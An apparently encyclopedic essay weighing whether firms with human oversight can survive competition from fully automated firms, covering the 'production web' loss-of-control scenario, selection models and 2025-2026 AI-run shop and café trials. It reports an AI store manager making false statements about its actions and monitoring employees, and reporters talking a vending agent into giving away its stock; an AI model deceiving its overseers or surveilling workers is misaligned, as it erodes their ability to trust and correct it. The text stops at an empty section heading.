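# Whether Firms Overseen by People Can Survive Competition from Fully Automated Firms

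## The claim that competition removes firms run by people

A firm whose costs stay above its rivals' has to charge more or earn less, and in time it usually shrinks, closes, or copies whatever makes the rivals cheaper. Economists call this market selection. Over the past decade, several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have applied the idea to the time and money a company spends on having people check its machines' decisions. They fear that competition will eliminate companies that keep people in charge, because these will be slower and more expensive than companies that do not, and that nobody will be able to steer the remaining economy.

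In a human-overseen firm, people review or approve the important decisions and can reverse them, no matter how much of the work machines do. In a fully automated firm, AI systems and machines do all the work and make all the decisions, even if people own it.

Much of the research on losing control of AI deals with a different danger, in which a system evades or resists its supervisors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, covers only this "active" kind in its chapter on the subject. A footnote excludes the "passive" kind, in which wide adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), following the report's 2025 edition, describes how people could lose control passively, without any system resisting them. People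 hand important decisions to AI systems, partly because competitors do and partly because they trust the results, and the decisions then grow too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. Competition is a major cause in this account, so much depends on whether it is strong enough to make people hand over these decisions.

### The production web

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave an early version of this claim in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagined companies with robot workers and robot owners, one of which turns steel into mining robots while another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other indefinitely, even if no person wanted anything either of them made.

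Alexander's loop could form by accident. In a post published on March 31, 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch described how ordinary competition might lead to it. Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader and research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the result the "production web."

In the story, technology companies sell "management assistant" software that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff, including some delicate tasks such as settling conflicts. The software spreads through nearly every industry and takes over management posts, sometimes up to the chief executive. Companies that don't automate much of their decision-making begin to fall behind, which puts pressure on all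 the others.

The most automated companies can now turn work around faster and handle more deals at once. They start to trade with one another. The first to do so are in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually the group needs no input from outside companies. One member develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

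Outsiders then lose sight of what the companies are doing. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Production eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

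Critch wrote several variants. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Critch's main lesson was that all the variants end the same way. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives if one walker wanders off or the leader changes. On this view, the competitive pressure to produce works as a "control loop" that favors faster production whichever company supplies it, so persuading a single company to keep its human managers achieves little.

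The story is limited as evidence because Critch assumed that companies which automate less "begin to fall behind." He gave no estimate of how far behind they fall, how quickly, or in which industries, and he cited policy work suggesting that competition will play out differently across industries.

### Why a board would give up its own check-ins

Readers of the post asked why a board of directors would let this happen to its own company, and Critch replied in the comments with a mechanism that the story had lacked. At first the board holds "alignment check-ins" with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The directors find that these meetings slow the company down, so they tell the system to act more and more on its own. The system may warn them that its decisions will drift from what they want, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but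 none can arrange an agreement to do so, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. Two other researchers in the thread, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, objected that AI systems that let their owners come to such harm would have to be badly misaligned already.

In this version of the claim, the firm stops having people review its decisions but stays in business with the same name, owners and customers. This change may be called conversion, and figures on business closures would not include it. The change also happens gradually. If a board reviews every large contract in January, a sample in June and only the quarterly totals by December, the firm has converted at some point, though perhaps nobody in the company could say when.

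Each board does what pays best given what the others do, and all end up with a result that none of them wanted, a problem familiar in economics. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a related case, in which N identical firms each decide what share of their workers to replace with AI. Replacing a worker saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI, but it also reduces the whole industry's sales by ℓ, because a person without wages buys less. The firm that replaces the worker bears only ℓ/N of that loss. Each firm therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its work, where k is how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. The share that would maximize the firms' combined profits is lower, (s − ℓ)/k.

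Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the gap with an AI system that costs 30 percent of the wage, workers who spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers who recover 30 percent of their lost pay. Each replacement then saves the firm 0.70 of a wage and costs the industry 0.35 of a wage in sales. With very many competitors, firms automate at twice the rate that would be best for them jointly. The same formula gives one and a half times that rate for two firms, and exactly that rate for a monopolist, which bears the entire loss. Firms that foresee the loss still automate too much, because each firm's choice is the most profitable one whatever the others do. For the same reason, a voluntary agreement to hold back would not enforce itself.

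The model covers layoffs and lost customers but not reviewers or boards, so it cannot show that firms will drop oversight. An extension in which AI also raises a firm's output comes closer to Critch's case. Each firm expects to gain market share by automating more than its rivals, but the gains cancel out when they all do so. Similarly, each firm could expect to gain an advantage in speed if its board skips check-ins, only for that advantage to disappear when every board does the same. The result also requires several competitors, so its relevance to real markets depends on how much competition they have.

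### The chief executive who insists on approval

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, retold the production web with more commercial detail. An automated steel manufacturer asks hundreds of suppliers for iron ore at once. Suppliers with automated sales systems quote in seconds. At the others, someone has to check the stock and consult a manager, which takes hours or days. Within months, the steel manufacturer buys only from the automated suppliers. Elsewhere, managers try to review purchasing decisions, but the system places hundreds of orders while they are still reading the first batch.

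Some executives in the retelling see the danger. One chief executive insists that a person approve major automated decisions, but a deal that takes her company hours takes its rivals only minutes. Her shareholders rebel once the company's quarterly results fall behind. Other companies keep a "human in the loop" policy on paper but stop applying it. When governments require human oversight by law, the automated companies threaten to leave for countries that do not.

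This adds two mechanisms that Critch's story barely mentions or omits. Customers can drive out the slower firm, most easily when their own purchasing is automated, and investors can force a firm to convert while it is still profitable. But the steel example is weaker than it looks because it compares automated suppliers with suppliers whose staff prepare quotations by hand. A human-overseen supplier could let software answer every routine inquiry in seconds and have people handle the contracts that could bankrupt it. An hour's wait may lose a one-off purchase but is unlikely to lose a three-year supply agreement. The chief executive's case is the better test because her company has already automated its decisions and only the approval is slow. How much she loses depends on how many decisions count as major and how long her customers will wait.

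### The argument in four premises

Without the narrative, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human oversight costs a firm something: the reviewers' pay, the delay, and the business that goes elsewhere during the delay.
2. As AI improves, this cost becomes large compared with the costs of rivals that do without oversight.
3. Firms with higher costs close, or they change until the difference is gone.
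4. No law and no preference among buyers offsets the difference across a large part of the economy.

If all four hold, human-overseen firms disappear from everywhere except the margins.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give the fullest defense of the first two premises in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of having a machine do a task falls steeply as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result does not fall in the same way, because human attention is limited and it can take a long time to learn whether a decision was good. More tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and firms gain by using unverified systems for them. The paper also calls the present arrangement, with people in the loop, unstable, because companies that automate entry-level work stop training the experts who would do the checking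 later, and because today's experts turn their knowledge into training data for their own replacements.

Catalini and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to invest in verification, which they expect to become a firm's most defensible advantage once raw output is cheap. That advice shows that the first premise is ambiguous. Oversight plainly has a gross cost, but the argument needs it to have a net cost after subtracting the losses that reviewers prevent and the revenue from customers who come because someone takes responsibility for the product.

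*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) comes nearest to asserting the second and third premises together. It predicts that AI systems will make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so that companies with strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive." This claim is cautiously worded and not supported by measurements. The paper's supporting reasons are about labor in general, but they also apply to human reviewers. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Employers must also provide minimum wages, social security contributions and safety standards for people, but very little of the kind for machines. On this account, existing law raises the cost of keeping people, which is the opposite of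 the protection ruled out by the fourth premise.

Critics of the argument usually cite one of three counterexamples. The first is the inefficient firm that stays in business for decades. If badly run firms often last, higher costs do not reliably close or change a firm, as the third premise claims they do. The second is the role that the law requires a person to fill whatever machines can do, and airline pilots are the standard case. This counts against the part of the fourth premise that concerns law. The third is the buyer who will pay more because a person made the product or provided the service, which counts against the part that concerns buyers. All three are compatible with the first two premises, that oversight is expensive and becoming more so.

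The claim also has versions that cover more or less of the economy. The strongest is that competition eliminates every firm that keeps people in charge, and a single lasting exception refutes it. But that would reassure few people if the exception were a handful of restaurants and string quartets while fully automated firms ran power, freight and finance. The weaker version, that firms overseen by people shrink to a negligible share of the important parts of the economy, is harder to refute and more worrying. A counterexample to it has to include an estimate of how much of the economy the surviving firms would make up.

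### Working in a firm, overseeing it, owning it and buying from it

People can be connected to a company in at least four ways, and arguments about one connection are often mistaken for arguments about another. An invented freight broker shows the difference. It finds trucks for manufacturers with goods to ship. It has sixty employees, and its founder owns all the shares and approves the larger contracts. Its customers are shipping managers at other firms.

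Suppose the founder installs software that chooses the truckers and sets the rates, and she gives up the power to overrule it. Forty employees stay on to phone drivers and inspect damaged pallets, as the software directs. People still work in the firm, but no person oversees it. Suppose instead that she lets everyone go except two experienced brokers, who read each contract above $20,000 and can cancel it. People oversee this firm, although its payroll is tiny. Comparing sixty salaries with the price of a software subscription would badly overstate what that oversight costs.

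Later she dismisses the two brokers as well and lives on the dividends. She now owns a fully automated firm. She could sell it or close it, but she no longer knows what it agrees to from day to day. If she then sells her shares to an investment fund that software manages on its own account, the shipping managers are the last people with any connection to the firm, and their only power over it is to take their business elsewhere. The manufacturers could also have handed their shipping to purchasing software earlier, while the two brokers were still reading contracts. People would still have overseen the firm, but it would have had no human buyers and no chance of a buyer paying extra to deal with a person.

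The literature moves among people's roles as workers, buyers, owners and overseers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model workers, and consider them as buyers only because wages pay for purchases. Kulveit and colleagues start from buying and working. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the United States economy and pay for labor about 60 percent, and they think both keep the economy responsive to people. Their remark about strict oversight is a separate claim, and it could be false even if wages fell to nothing. Ownership is also separate from oversight. Davidson notes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that an owner could let AI systems earn as much as possible without supervision and still hold the capital. In Critch's story, the directors still hold their positions and people still buy the cheap goods long after the check-ins have stopped.

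## When a firm with higher costs can survive

The argument's third premise, that firms with higher costs close or change, is about markets in general, and economists were disputing it long before anyone worried about automated firms. Much of the dispute was about the idea that markets select firms roughly as nature selects organisms.

### Markets and natural selection

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) tried to explain how economists can predict what businesses will do when the businesses know too little to find the most profitable course. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Before long, only the travelers on that road are still moving, although none of them chose it for its gas. If the gas supply then moves to another road, travelers stranded there can set off again,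 and the pattern of traffic changes although no traveler has changed direction.

Competition can change firms as a group even if no individual firm changes. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that the rise did not affect their hiring. The firms that already used little labor now have lower costs than the rest and a better chance of surviving, so the average firm ends up using less labor. Human oversight could decline in the same way, without any board deciding to drop it, if some firms start out with less of it and have lower costs as a result.

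In Alchian's account, however, a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the largest profit possible, and it earns that profit by being better than its actual competitors. A company with a slow and expensive board review can last indefinitely if its rivals have one too, and it becomes vulnerable only when a competitor operates without one. Alchian therefore thought that the spread of a practice depends on how likely someone is to try it and how likely it is to succeed once tried.

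Alchian compares imitation among firms to heredity among organisms. Firms that cannot work out the best policy copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and they may copy the wrong thing. For example, a company could dismiss its reviewers because it attributes a rival's success to automated management, and gain nothing because the real cause was a cheap lease.

Three years later Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in an essay on economic method. He argued that economists may treat firms as if they maximized their returns, because a business that does otherwise tends to lose resources and can last only if someone adds more from outside. A rich founder or a government, for example, could pay for oversight that customers do not pay for. Friedman also discussed the hypothesis that in a competitive industry an employer's prejudice cannot by itself sustain racial discrimination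 in hiring, though the prejudices of customers or fellow employees can. Under this hypothesis, discrimination will also be more common where there is more monopoly. The same reasoning applies to an owner's wish to keep people in charge, though that is a far more attractive motive. The wish could survive under monopoly or where customers share it, but otherwise competition would gradually eliminate it.

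Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in a Yale dissertation, which appeared as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He built simple models of an industry whose firms compete and evolve. Winter recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that Friedman's conclusion depended on several unstated assumptions.

Competition eliminates firms with higher costs only under certain conditions. Profitable firms have to spend their profits on growth instead of paying them all out, and they have to keep behaving in the way that made them profitable. Market conditions also have to hold steady long enough for the less profitable firms to run out of money. A fully automated firm may behave more consistently than any company of the 1960s, because it can install the same software in every new branch. Market conditions are less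 likely to hold steady while AI systems improve every few months, since the cheapest way to run a company this year may not be the cheapest next year.

### The survival condition

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, put selection into a form precise enough to calculate with. In their model each firm sells its own version of a product, and three numbers describe the firm:

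- d is its customer appeal, the extra amount per unit that buyers would pay for its version compared with an average one. It is negative if they would pay less.
- w is its input price, what it pays for one unit of the labor, machinery and materials it uses.
- e is its efficiency, the number of units of output it gets from one unit of input.

Dividing w by e gives the firm's cost per unit. The firm can stay in the market if

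d − w/e ≥ cutoff,

where the survival cutoff is the same for every firm selling the product. It is normally a negative number, because cost enters with a minus sign. For a firm of average appeal, with d = 0, a cutoff of −11 means that it can survive with a unit cost of up to 11. A dollar of extra appeal makes up for exactly a dollar of extra cost.

The cutoff is hQ − a, where Q is the industry's total sales, h is the amount by which each unit sold lowers the price every firm can get, and a is the price buyers would pay for the first unit of an average version if nobody else were selling. When automated firms add output, Q rises and the cutoff rises with it, so an overseen firm can fall below the cutoff even though nothing about the firm has changed.

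A firm above the line earns

(d − w/e − cutoff)² / 4g.

The number g measures how reluctant buyers are to shift purchases from one version to another. A higher g means lower substitutability, so a small price cut attracts fewer customers from rivals. The part in parentheses is the firm's headroom, its distance above the cutoff. Headroom is squared because it raises both the margin on each unit and the number of units sold. The most profitable price exceeds unit cost by half the headroom, and at that price the firm sells a quantity equal to the headroom divided by 2g.

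Suppose g = 1, the cutoff is −11, and two firms have average appeal. The human-overseen firm has a unit cost of 10, which gives it headroom of 1. It charges 10.50, sells half a unit and earns 0.25. The fully automated firm has a unit cost of 6, which gives it headroom of 5. It charges 8.50 and earns 6.25. Both survive, though the automated firm sells five times as much. The table shows what happens if automated entrants then push the cutoff up.

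| Cutoff | Automated firm's profit | Overseen firm's profit at average appeal | Appeal the overseen firm needs to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −11 | 6.25 | 0.25 | none |
| −8 | 1.00 | closes | 2 |
| −6.5 | 0.06 | closes | 3.5 |

The last column gives the minimum appeal an overseen firm needs to survive. A firm exactly at the cutoff has no headroom and so sells nothing. At a cutoff of −8, an overseen firm with appeal worth 3 sells half as much as its automated rival. To sell the same amount, it needs appeal worth 4, which is the whole cost gap between them. If the goal is for overseen firms to keep a substantial share of a market, the relevant figure is the appeal needed for equal sales rather than the minimum.

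### What raises and lowers the cutoff

The three cutoffs in the table are assumptions, but in the model of Foster and colleagues, entry determines the cutoff. A founder pays an unrecoverable cost s before learning how appealing and efficient her firm will be. She opens the firm if it clears the cutoff. Founders keep entering until the profit they expect before paying equals s.

In a simplified case, suppose that every potential entrant is a fully automated firm with a unit cost of 6 and average appeal. Such firms keep entering until the profit of each has fallen to the entry cost, s. With g = 1, the cutoff is −11 when the entry cost is 6.25, −8 when it is 1, and −6.5 when it is about 0.06. In general, an existing overseen firm in this simplified case survives if its cost gap, minus its advantage in appeal, is no more than 2√(gs).

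Higher values of g and s therefore both help weaker firms survive, and Foster and colleagues prove this for the full model as well. When substitutability is low, a cheaper rival cannot easily draw customers away from a firm with higher costs. If g were 4 instead of 1 and the entry cost stayed at 1, the overseen firm in the example could survive the entire cost gap of 4 with no extra appeal. When entry is expensive, fewer founders start firms, so fewer efficient competitors appear. AI could weaken this protection by making entry cheaper, even if the cost gap stayed the same. A refinery will still be expensive to build, but a brokerage that needs no staff and rents its computing power can start up with little money at risk.

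High entry costs also protect existing firms more than new ones. The overseen firm that earns 0.25 at a cutoff of −11 has already paid its entry cost, so it gains by staying open. But nobody would pay 6.25 to start a firm they knew would cost 10 a unit to run. Overseen firms might last for years in such a market, but no one would replace those that closed because of a fire or a founder's retirement.

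### Where a law, a preference or weak competition comes in

Each of the three things that might protect overseen firms affects a different part of the condition. A human premium, the extra amount buyers will pay for a product made or a service provided by a person, raises d. Oversight can also lower d by causing delays. The chief executive described by Grey and Segerie lost deals because of such delays, which would have hurt her even if the reviewers had worked for free.

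A mandate is a law, regulation or binding contract that requires a person in a given role, and it changes rivals' costs. Suppose the reviewers account for the whole cost gap of 4 in the example and a law obliges every seller to have them. Every firm's unit cost is then 10. With an entry cost of 1, the cutoff settles at −12, and the overseen firm, which had been closing, now earns as much as its rivals. Buyers pay for this through a rise in the typical price from 7 to 11. A law that requires only a person's signature, at a cost of 1 per unit, helps the overseen firm much less. Rivals' unit cost rises to 7, the cutoff moves to −9, and a firm with real reviewers still needs appeal worth 1 to survive.

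Weak competition, through a high g or a high s, lowers the cutoff itself. It is the least selective of the three because it protects every firm with high costs, including badly run ones. The employment rules that Kulveit and colleagues describe have the opposite effect, because they raise w for any firm that employs people.

### A test on concrete, bread and ice

Foster and colleagues also measured how much appeal and efficiency each matter to survival in real industries. Most data on factories record revenue but not prices, so a plant can look efficient when it is only charging more. The researchers therefore chose eleven American products so uniform that a ton or a cubic yard from one plant is much like one from another: cardboard boxes, white bread, carbon black, roasted coffee, ready-mixed concrete, oak flooring, gasoline, block ice, processed ice, hardwood plywood and raw cane sugar.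 For these products, the Census of Manufactures, which covers the country's factories every five years, records physical quantities as well as sales. The researchers mainly used the censuses of 1982, 1987, 1992 and 1997.

Physical efficiency was the quantity a plant produced from a given amount of labor, equipment, materials and energy. A plant that paid unusually high prices for materials or energy also scored as inefficient, so the measure is close to the unit cost w/e in the model.

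Measuring appeal took another step because popular plants tend to raise their prices, so high prices and high sales often go together. To find out how buyers respond to price, the economists used only the price differences that arose from differences in efficiency, which should affect buyers only through the price. For concrete, this method showed that a 1 percent price increase reduced a plant's sales by almost 6 percent, whereas a simple comparison of prices and sales suggested less than 1 percent. The economists treated the difference between a plant's actual sales and the sales its price predicted, including the effect of local incomes, as the plant's own level of demand.

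About 20 percent of the plants closed within five years. Foster and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in demand lowered the chance of closing by 5.0 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in efficiency lowered it by 1.2 points. The coefficients and standard deviations in their tables imply a somewhat wider gap, about 5.5 points for demand and 0.9 for efficiency. The pattern was much the same when larger plants were given more weight. In the 2008 version, published in the *American Economic Review*, they still concluded that earlier studies had understated the effects of both demand and efficiency on survival because those studies mixed price with efficiency.

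Much of the difference between the effects of demand and efficiency on survival comes from plants varying more in demand, which weakens the case that firms can survive by competing on appeal instead of cost. A plant one standard deviation above average in demand sold about three times as much as the average plant at the same price, while a plant one standard deviation above average in efficiency produced only about 30 percent more from the same inputs. The difference is smaller for equal changes in each: by the paper's coefficients, doubling a plant's demand lowers its chance of closing by roughly 3.3 percentage points, and doubling its efficiency lowers it by 2.4. If full automation cut costs by far more than they usually vary among cement mixers and bakeries, efficiency could matter much more than it did in this sample.

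Among plants that stayed open, differences in demand also lasted longer, with about 62 percent remaining after five years, compared with 31 percent for differences in efficiency. Foster and colleagues suggest that this persistence helps explain why demand had the larger effect, since owners consider future profits when they decide whether to close. Efficiency gaps may fade more slowly between overseen and fully automated firms. An ordinary plant that falls behind can improve its methods and catch up, but if the gap comes from the cost of human review, an overseen firm may be unable to close it without giving up the review.

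The study's measure of demand is also broad, and may include small differences in quality, a convenient location, or the lack of another supplier nearby. More than two-thirds of the observations come from concrete plants, which ship most of their output less than 100 miles, so some of what looks like appeal to customers is probably weak local competition. The study does not measure a human premium. It also follows plants rather than firms, and a company can close one plant and keep operating another.

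### Speed and conversion

The model compares the long-run outcomes that an industry reaches after firms have finished entering and closing. It does not show how long this takes, but the data contain some signs that it is slow. Weighted by revenue, new plants were about 10 percent more efficient than continuing ones and charged about 5 percent less, but they were slow to win customers. Counting all plants equally, those that had first appeared in the census ten years earlier still sold about 27 percent less at a given price than the oldest plants. If customers are as slow to move to automated entrants, overseen firms could keep much of their business for years after the entrants become cheaper.

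Some research suggests that a weaker kind of organization may last indefinitely. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition takes a very long time to settle. In many cases, inferior strategies in these models survive if they gain a large enough foothold early. Firms run by people already have that foothold in most industries. But firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the early leader loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, if a few overseen firms outlived their rivals by a decade, that would be weak evidence of resilience without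 knowing how many had started.

The model also leaves out conversion, since each firm's appeal and costs never change and it can only produce or close. By contrast, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, which Winter wrote with Richard Nelson in 1982, firms follow established rules but also search for better ones, so an industry can change without any firm closing.

In the worked example, at a cutoff of −11, the overseen firm is safe from closure and earns 0.25. If it dismissed its reviewers, cut its unit cost to 6 and lost no appeal, it would earn 6.25. At a cutoff of −8, it would earn only 1 after the same changes. Weak competition keeps the overseen firm open but also makes dismissing the reviewers more profitable. Oversight is the more profitable choice only if buyers value it at 4 or more per unit, the full cost gap, although a value of 2 is enough to prevent closure at a cutoff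 of −8. A mandate can remove the option of dismissing the reviewers for as long as officials enforce it. Without an enforced mandate or buyers who value oversight that highly, the firm remains overseen only if its owners are willing to earn less.

Most of the efficiency gains in the eleven industries came from plants that stayed open. Productivity grew by about 5.1 percent over five years, and improvements within continuing plants accounted for 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points of that, depending on the method. Replacing closing plants with new ones added about 1.35 points. Gasoline dominates these averages because it made up almost four-fifths of the sample's revenue.

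## What businesses run by AI have achieved so far

The worked example assumed a cost gap, and the claim that competition removes overseen firms depends on such a gap. During 2025 and 2026, a few companies put AI systems in charge of businesses with paying customers. None of these businesses clearly meets the definition of a fully automated firm, because people still do some of the work, approve some of the decisions, or both.

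An AI system can hold an executive title without making a company's major decisions. The Chinese gaming company NetDragon Websoft made a virtual executive, Tang Yu, the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary in August 2022, and the spirits company Dictador appointed a humanoid robot the same year. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*, both were decision-support tools, and human executives still made the major decisions.

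### Vending machines

The longest record comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives AI agents (models that can place orders, send email and spend money) small businesses to run. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the agents used tools well and coped with small tasks but planned poorly and put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One agent sold credits for drinks at its happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from its customers on very poor terms. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in. By the definitions used here, these businesses were overseen firms with very few people.

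In Project Vend, a joint experiment involving the AI developer Anthropic, an agent named Claudius ran a small shop, first on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and in a second phase on Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic reported that the shop did better in the second phase and that Claudius had become much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith. Anthropic had also rewritten the instructions, added tools and given Claudius colleagues, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the newer models alone. But it had not trained any model specifically to run a shop.

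Customers acting in bad faith were a harder problem. In December 2025, reporters working on a story for *The Wall Street Journal* talked the agent running a vending machine in their newsroom into giving away its whole stock. A supplier or competitor could do the same for money, so an unsupervised firm would need to withstand such pressure every day.

Four months later, Andon Labs described vending machines as "too easy" for the leading models, in a post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The company's founders had published Vending-Bench, a simulator of a vending business, in 2025. By November of that year, *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) had described the simulator as saturated, with language models outperforming people, although the human score came from a single participant. Andon Labs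 responded to this progress by choosing harder businesses, so its losses in 2026 come from a more difficult test than its losses in 2025 and do not show that the agents stopped improving.

### A shop and a café with human staff

For a harder test, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave an AI agent, Luna, a company credit card and told it to open a store for less than $100,000 and make a profit. SFist (2026) reported that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that the founders did not expect the shop to be lucrative. Luna created and stocked the shop and recruited staff, but scheduled nobody for opening day. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, adds that Luna made false statements about its actions, monitored employees and,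 because of system errors, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

Thirteen days in, *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, described rising revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a new book club. In September, a reporter from *SFGate*, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found the store empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. The clerk could not sell him a soda, so the reporter had to order it from Luna through a telephone receiver, and Luna at first misheard the order as "lollipop." The store had $60,000 left of its original $100,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models.

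Luna made the shop's most publicized decision, to dismiss an employee, only after prompting from a person. The employee, dismissed in August, had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, as Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna had hired three people in all, according to Pirate Wires. *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), by the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, described how the dismissal came about. The employee handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory, and Luna had been telling staff not to worry about lateness. After an Andon Labs staffer asked it to find and review the handbook, Luna noticed the pattern and advised a formal warning. The staffer replied that the employee had already received several warnings, and shared his own doubts about whether the job was "the right fit." Luna then recommended dismissal. Andon Labs described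 its input as a leading question, and its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said a human manager would have acted much earlier.

A person therefore supplied the evidence, the prompt and most of the conclusion. The *SFGate* reporter also wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store himself while an AI kept a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. The shop is an overseen firm with an AI manager and human workers.

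Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is harder to classify. It opened on April 18, 2026, under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Baristas make and serve the coffee, and Mona handles almost everything else, including stock and hiring. Fortune (2026) reported that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers on its own. Petersson describes the company's businesses as having no human "decision-makers." If that is true of the café, people work there but nobody oversees it, like the freight broker whose staff took their orders from software. The café would still not be fully automated and would still pay its baristas, so the trial could at most show what a business saves by replacing its manager.

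The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left of its budget of over $21,000, mostly because of one-time setup costs. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) estimated that the café had 50 to 80 customers a day, many of them curious about the AI. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported that by November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's token costs equaled or exceeded the café's revenue.

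A token bill equal to the takings from nine purchases is small, and a busy café could absorb it unless the bill grew as fast as the orders. Judging by these figures, Mona's main problem appears to be a shortage of customers, and novelty probably accounted for a good deal of the early sales. In terms of the survival condition, the café's appeal fell, and cheaper computing alone would not restore it.

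Other companies have automated the physical work but not the management. In August 2026, the Chinese retailer JD.com opened a coffee shop in Beijing where robots grind, brew and serve. The shop made 202 cups in one hour, according to *JD.com launches 24-hour unmanned coffee shop in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026). In early November, the robotics company Agibot had six robots stock shelves and prepare food in a livestreamed convenience-store trial (*Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test*, Vending Times, 2026). The Beijing shop is one outlet of a large company, and the Agibot store was a one-day demonstration. A fully automated café would need to combine robots like those in Beijing with a better AI manager than the one in Stockholm.

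### The simulated theme park

Simulations remove the physical work and let researchers compare AI systems with people on the same task. Researchers at the startup Skyfall AI built Mini Amusement Parks, a game in which the player manages a theme park on a 20-by-20 grid. Each morning the player takes one action, such as building a ride or hiring a mechanic, and simulated guests then spend the day in the park. The score is the park's final value, which counts cash, the resale price of rides and shops, and a little for completed research. An easy game lasts 50 days, while a medium game lasts 100 and rewards planning, because the player must unlock better attractions through research.

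Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues expressed each score as a percentage of the human result.

| Player | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.80 | 4.44 |
| Grok 4 | 2.82 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.28 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.82 | 0.52 |
| Small agent trained only on this game | 7.83 | 2.08 |

Claude and Gemini took no action in over 40 percent of turns. Models other than GPT-5 almost never built an advanced roller coaster after paying to research it. A simple rule of placing rides near water and close together worked better than the locations the models chose.

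The gap overstates human superiority because the two sides played under different conditions. The human scores came from an online leaderboard whose players could share strategies and retry a layout as often as they liked. The language models had the manual and a record of their last five moves. The researchers therefore call the human score a ceiling to aim for. When GPT-5 could first practice for 100 simulated days, its medium score rose to 6.52 percent, though practice helped few of the other models. The tests also used models from 2025, and an AI-run firm starting today would use far stronger ones.

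Another experiment led toward Skyfall's product. The researchers let GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, try out several plans in a perfect copy of the game before each move. Looking only four steps ahead raised its score in the medium game from 0.44 to 1.60 percent. When a language model had to predict the outcomes instead, its poor forecasts lowered the score in the easy game from 0.29 to 0.06.

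Skyfall's newer benchmark tests how models adapt as business conditions change. Gil reported in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (2026) that current models did well on its simple tasks but struggled where decisions had long-term consequences. Skyfall sells an alternative to relying on language models alone, so it has a commercial interest in tests that language models fail.

### Three small companies under Steve-001

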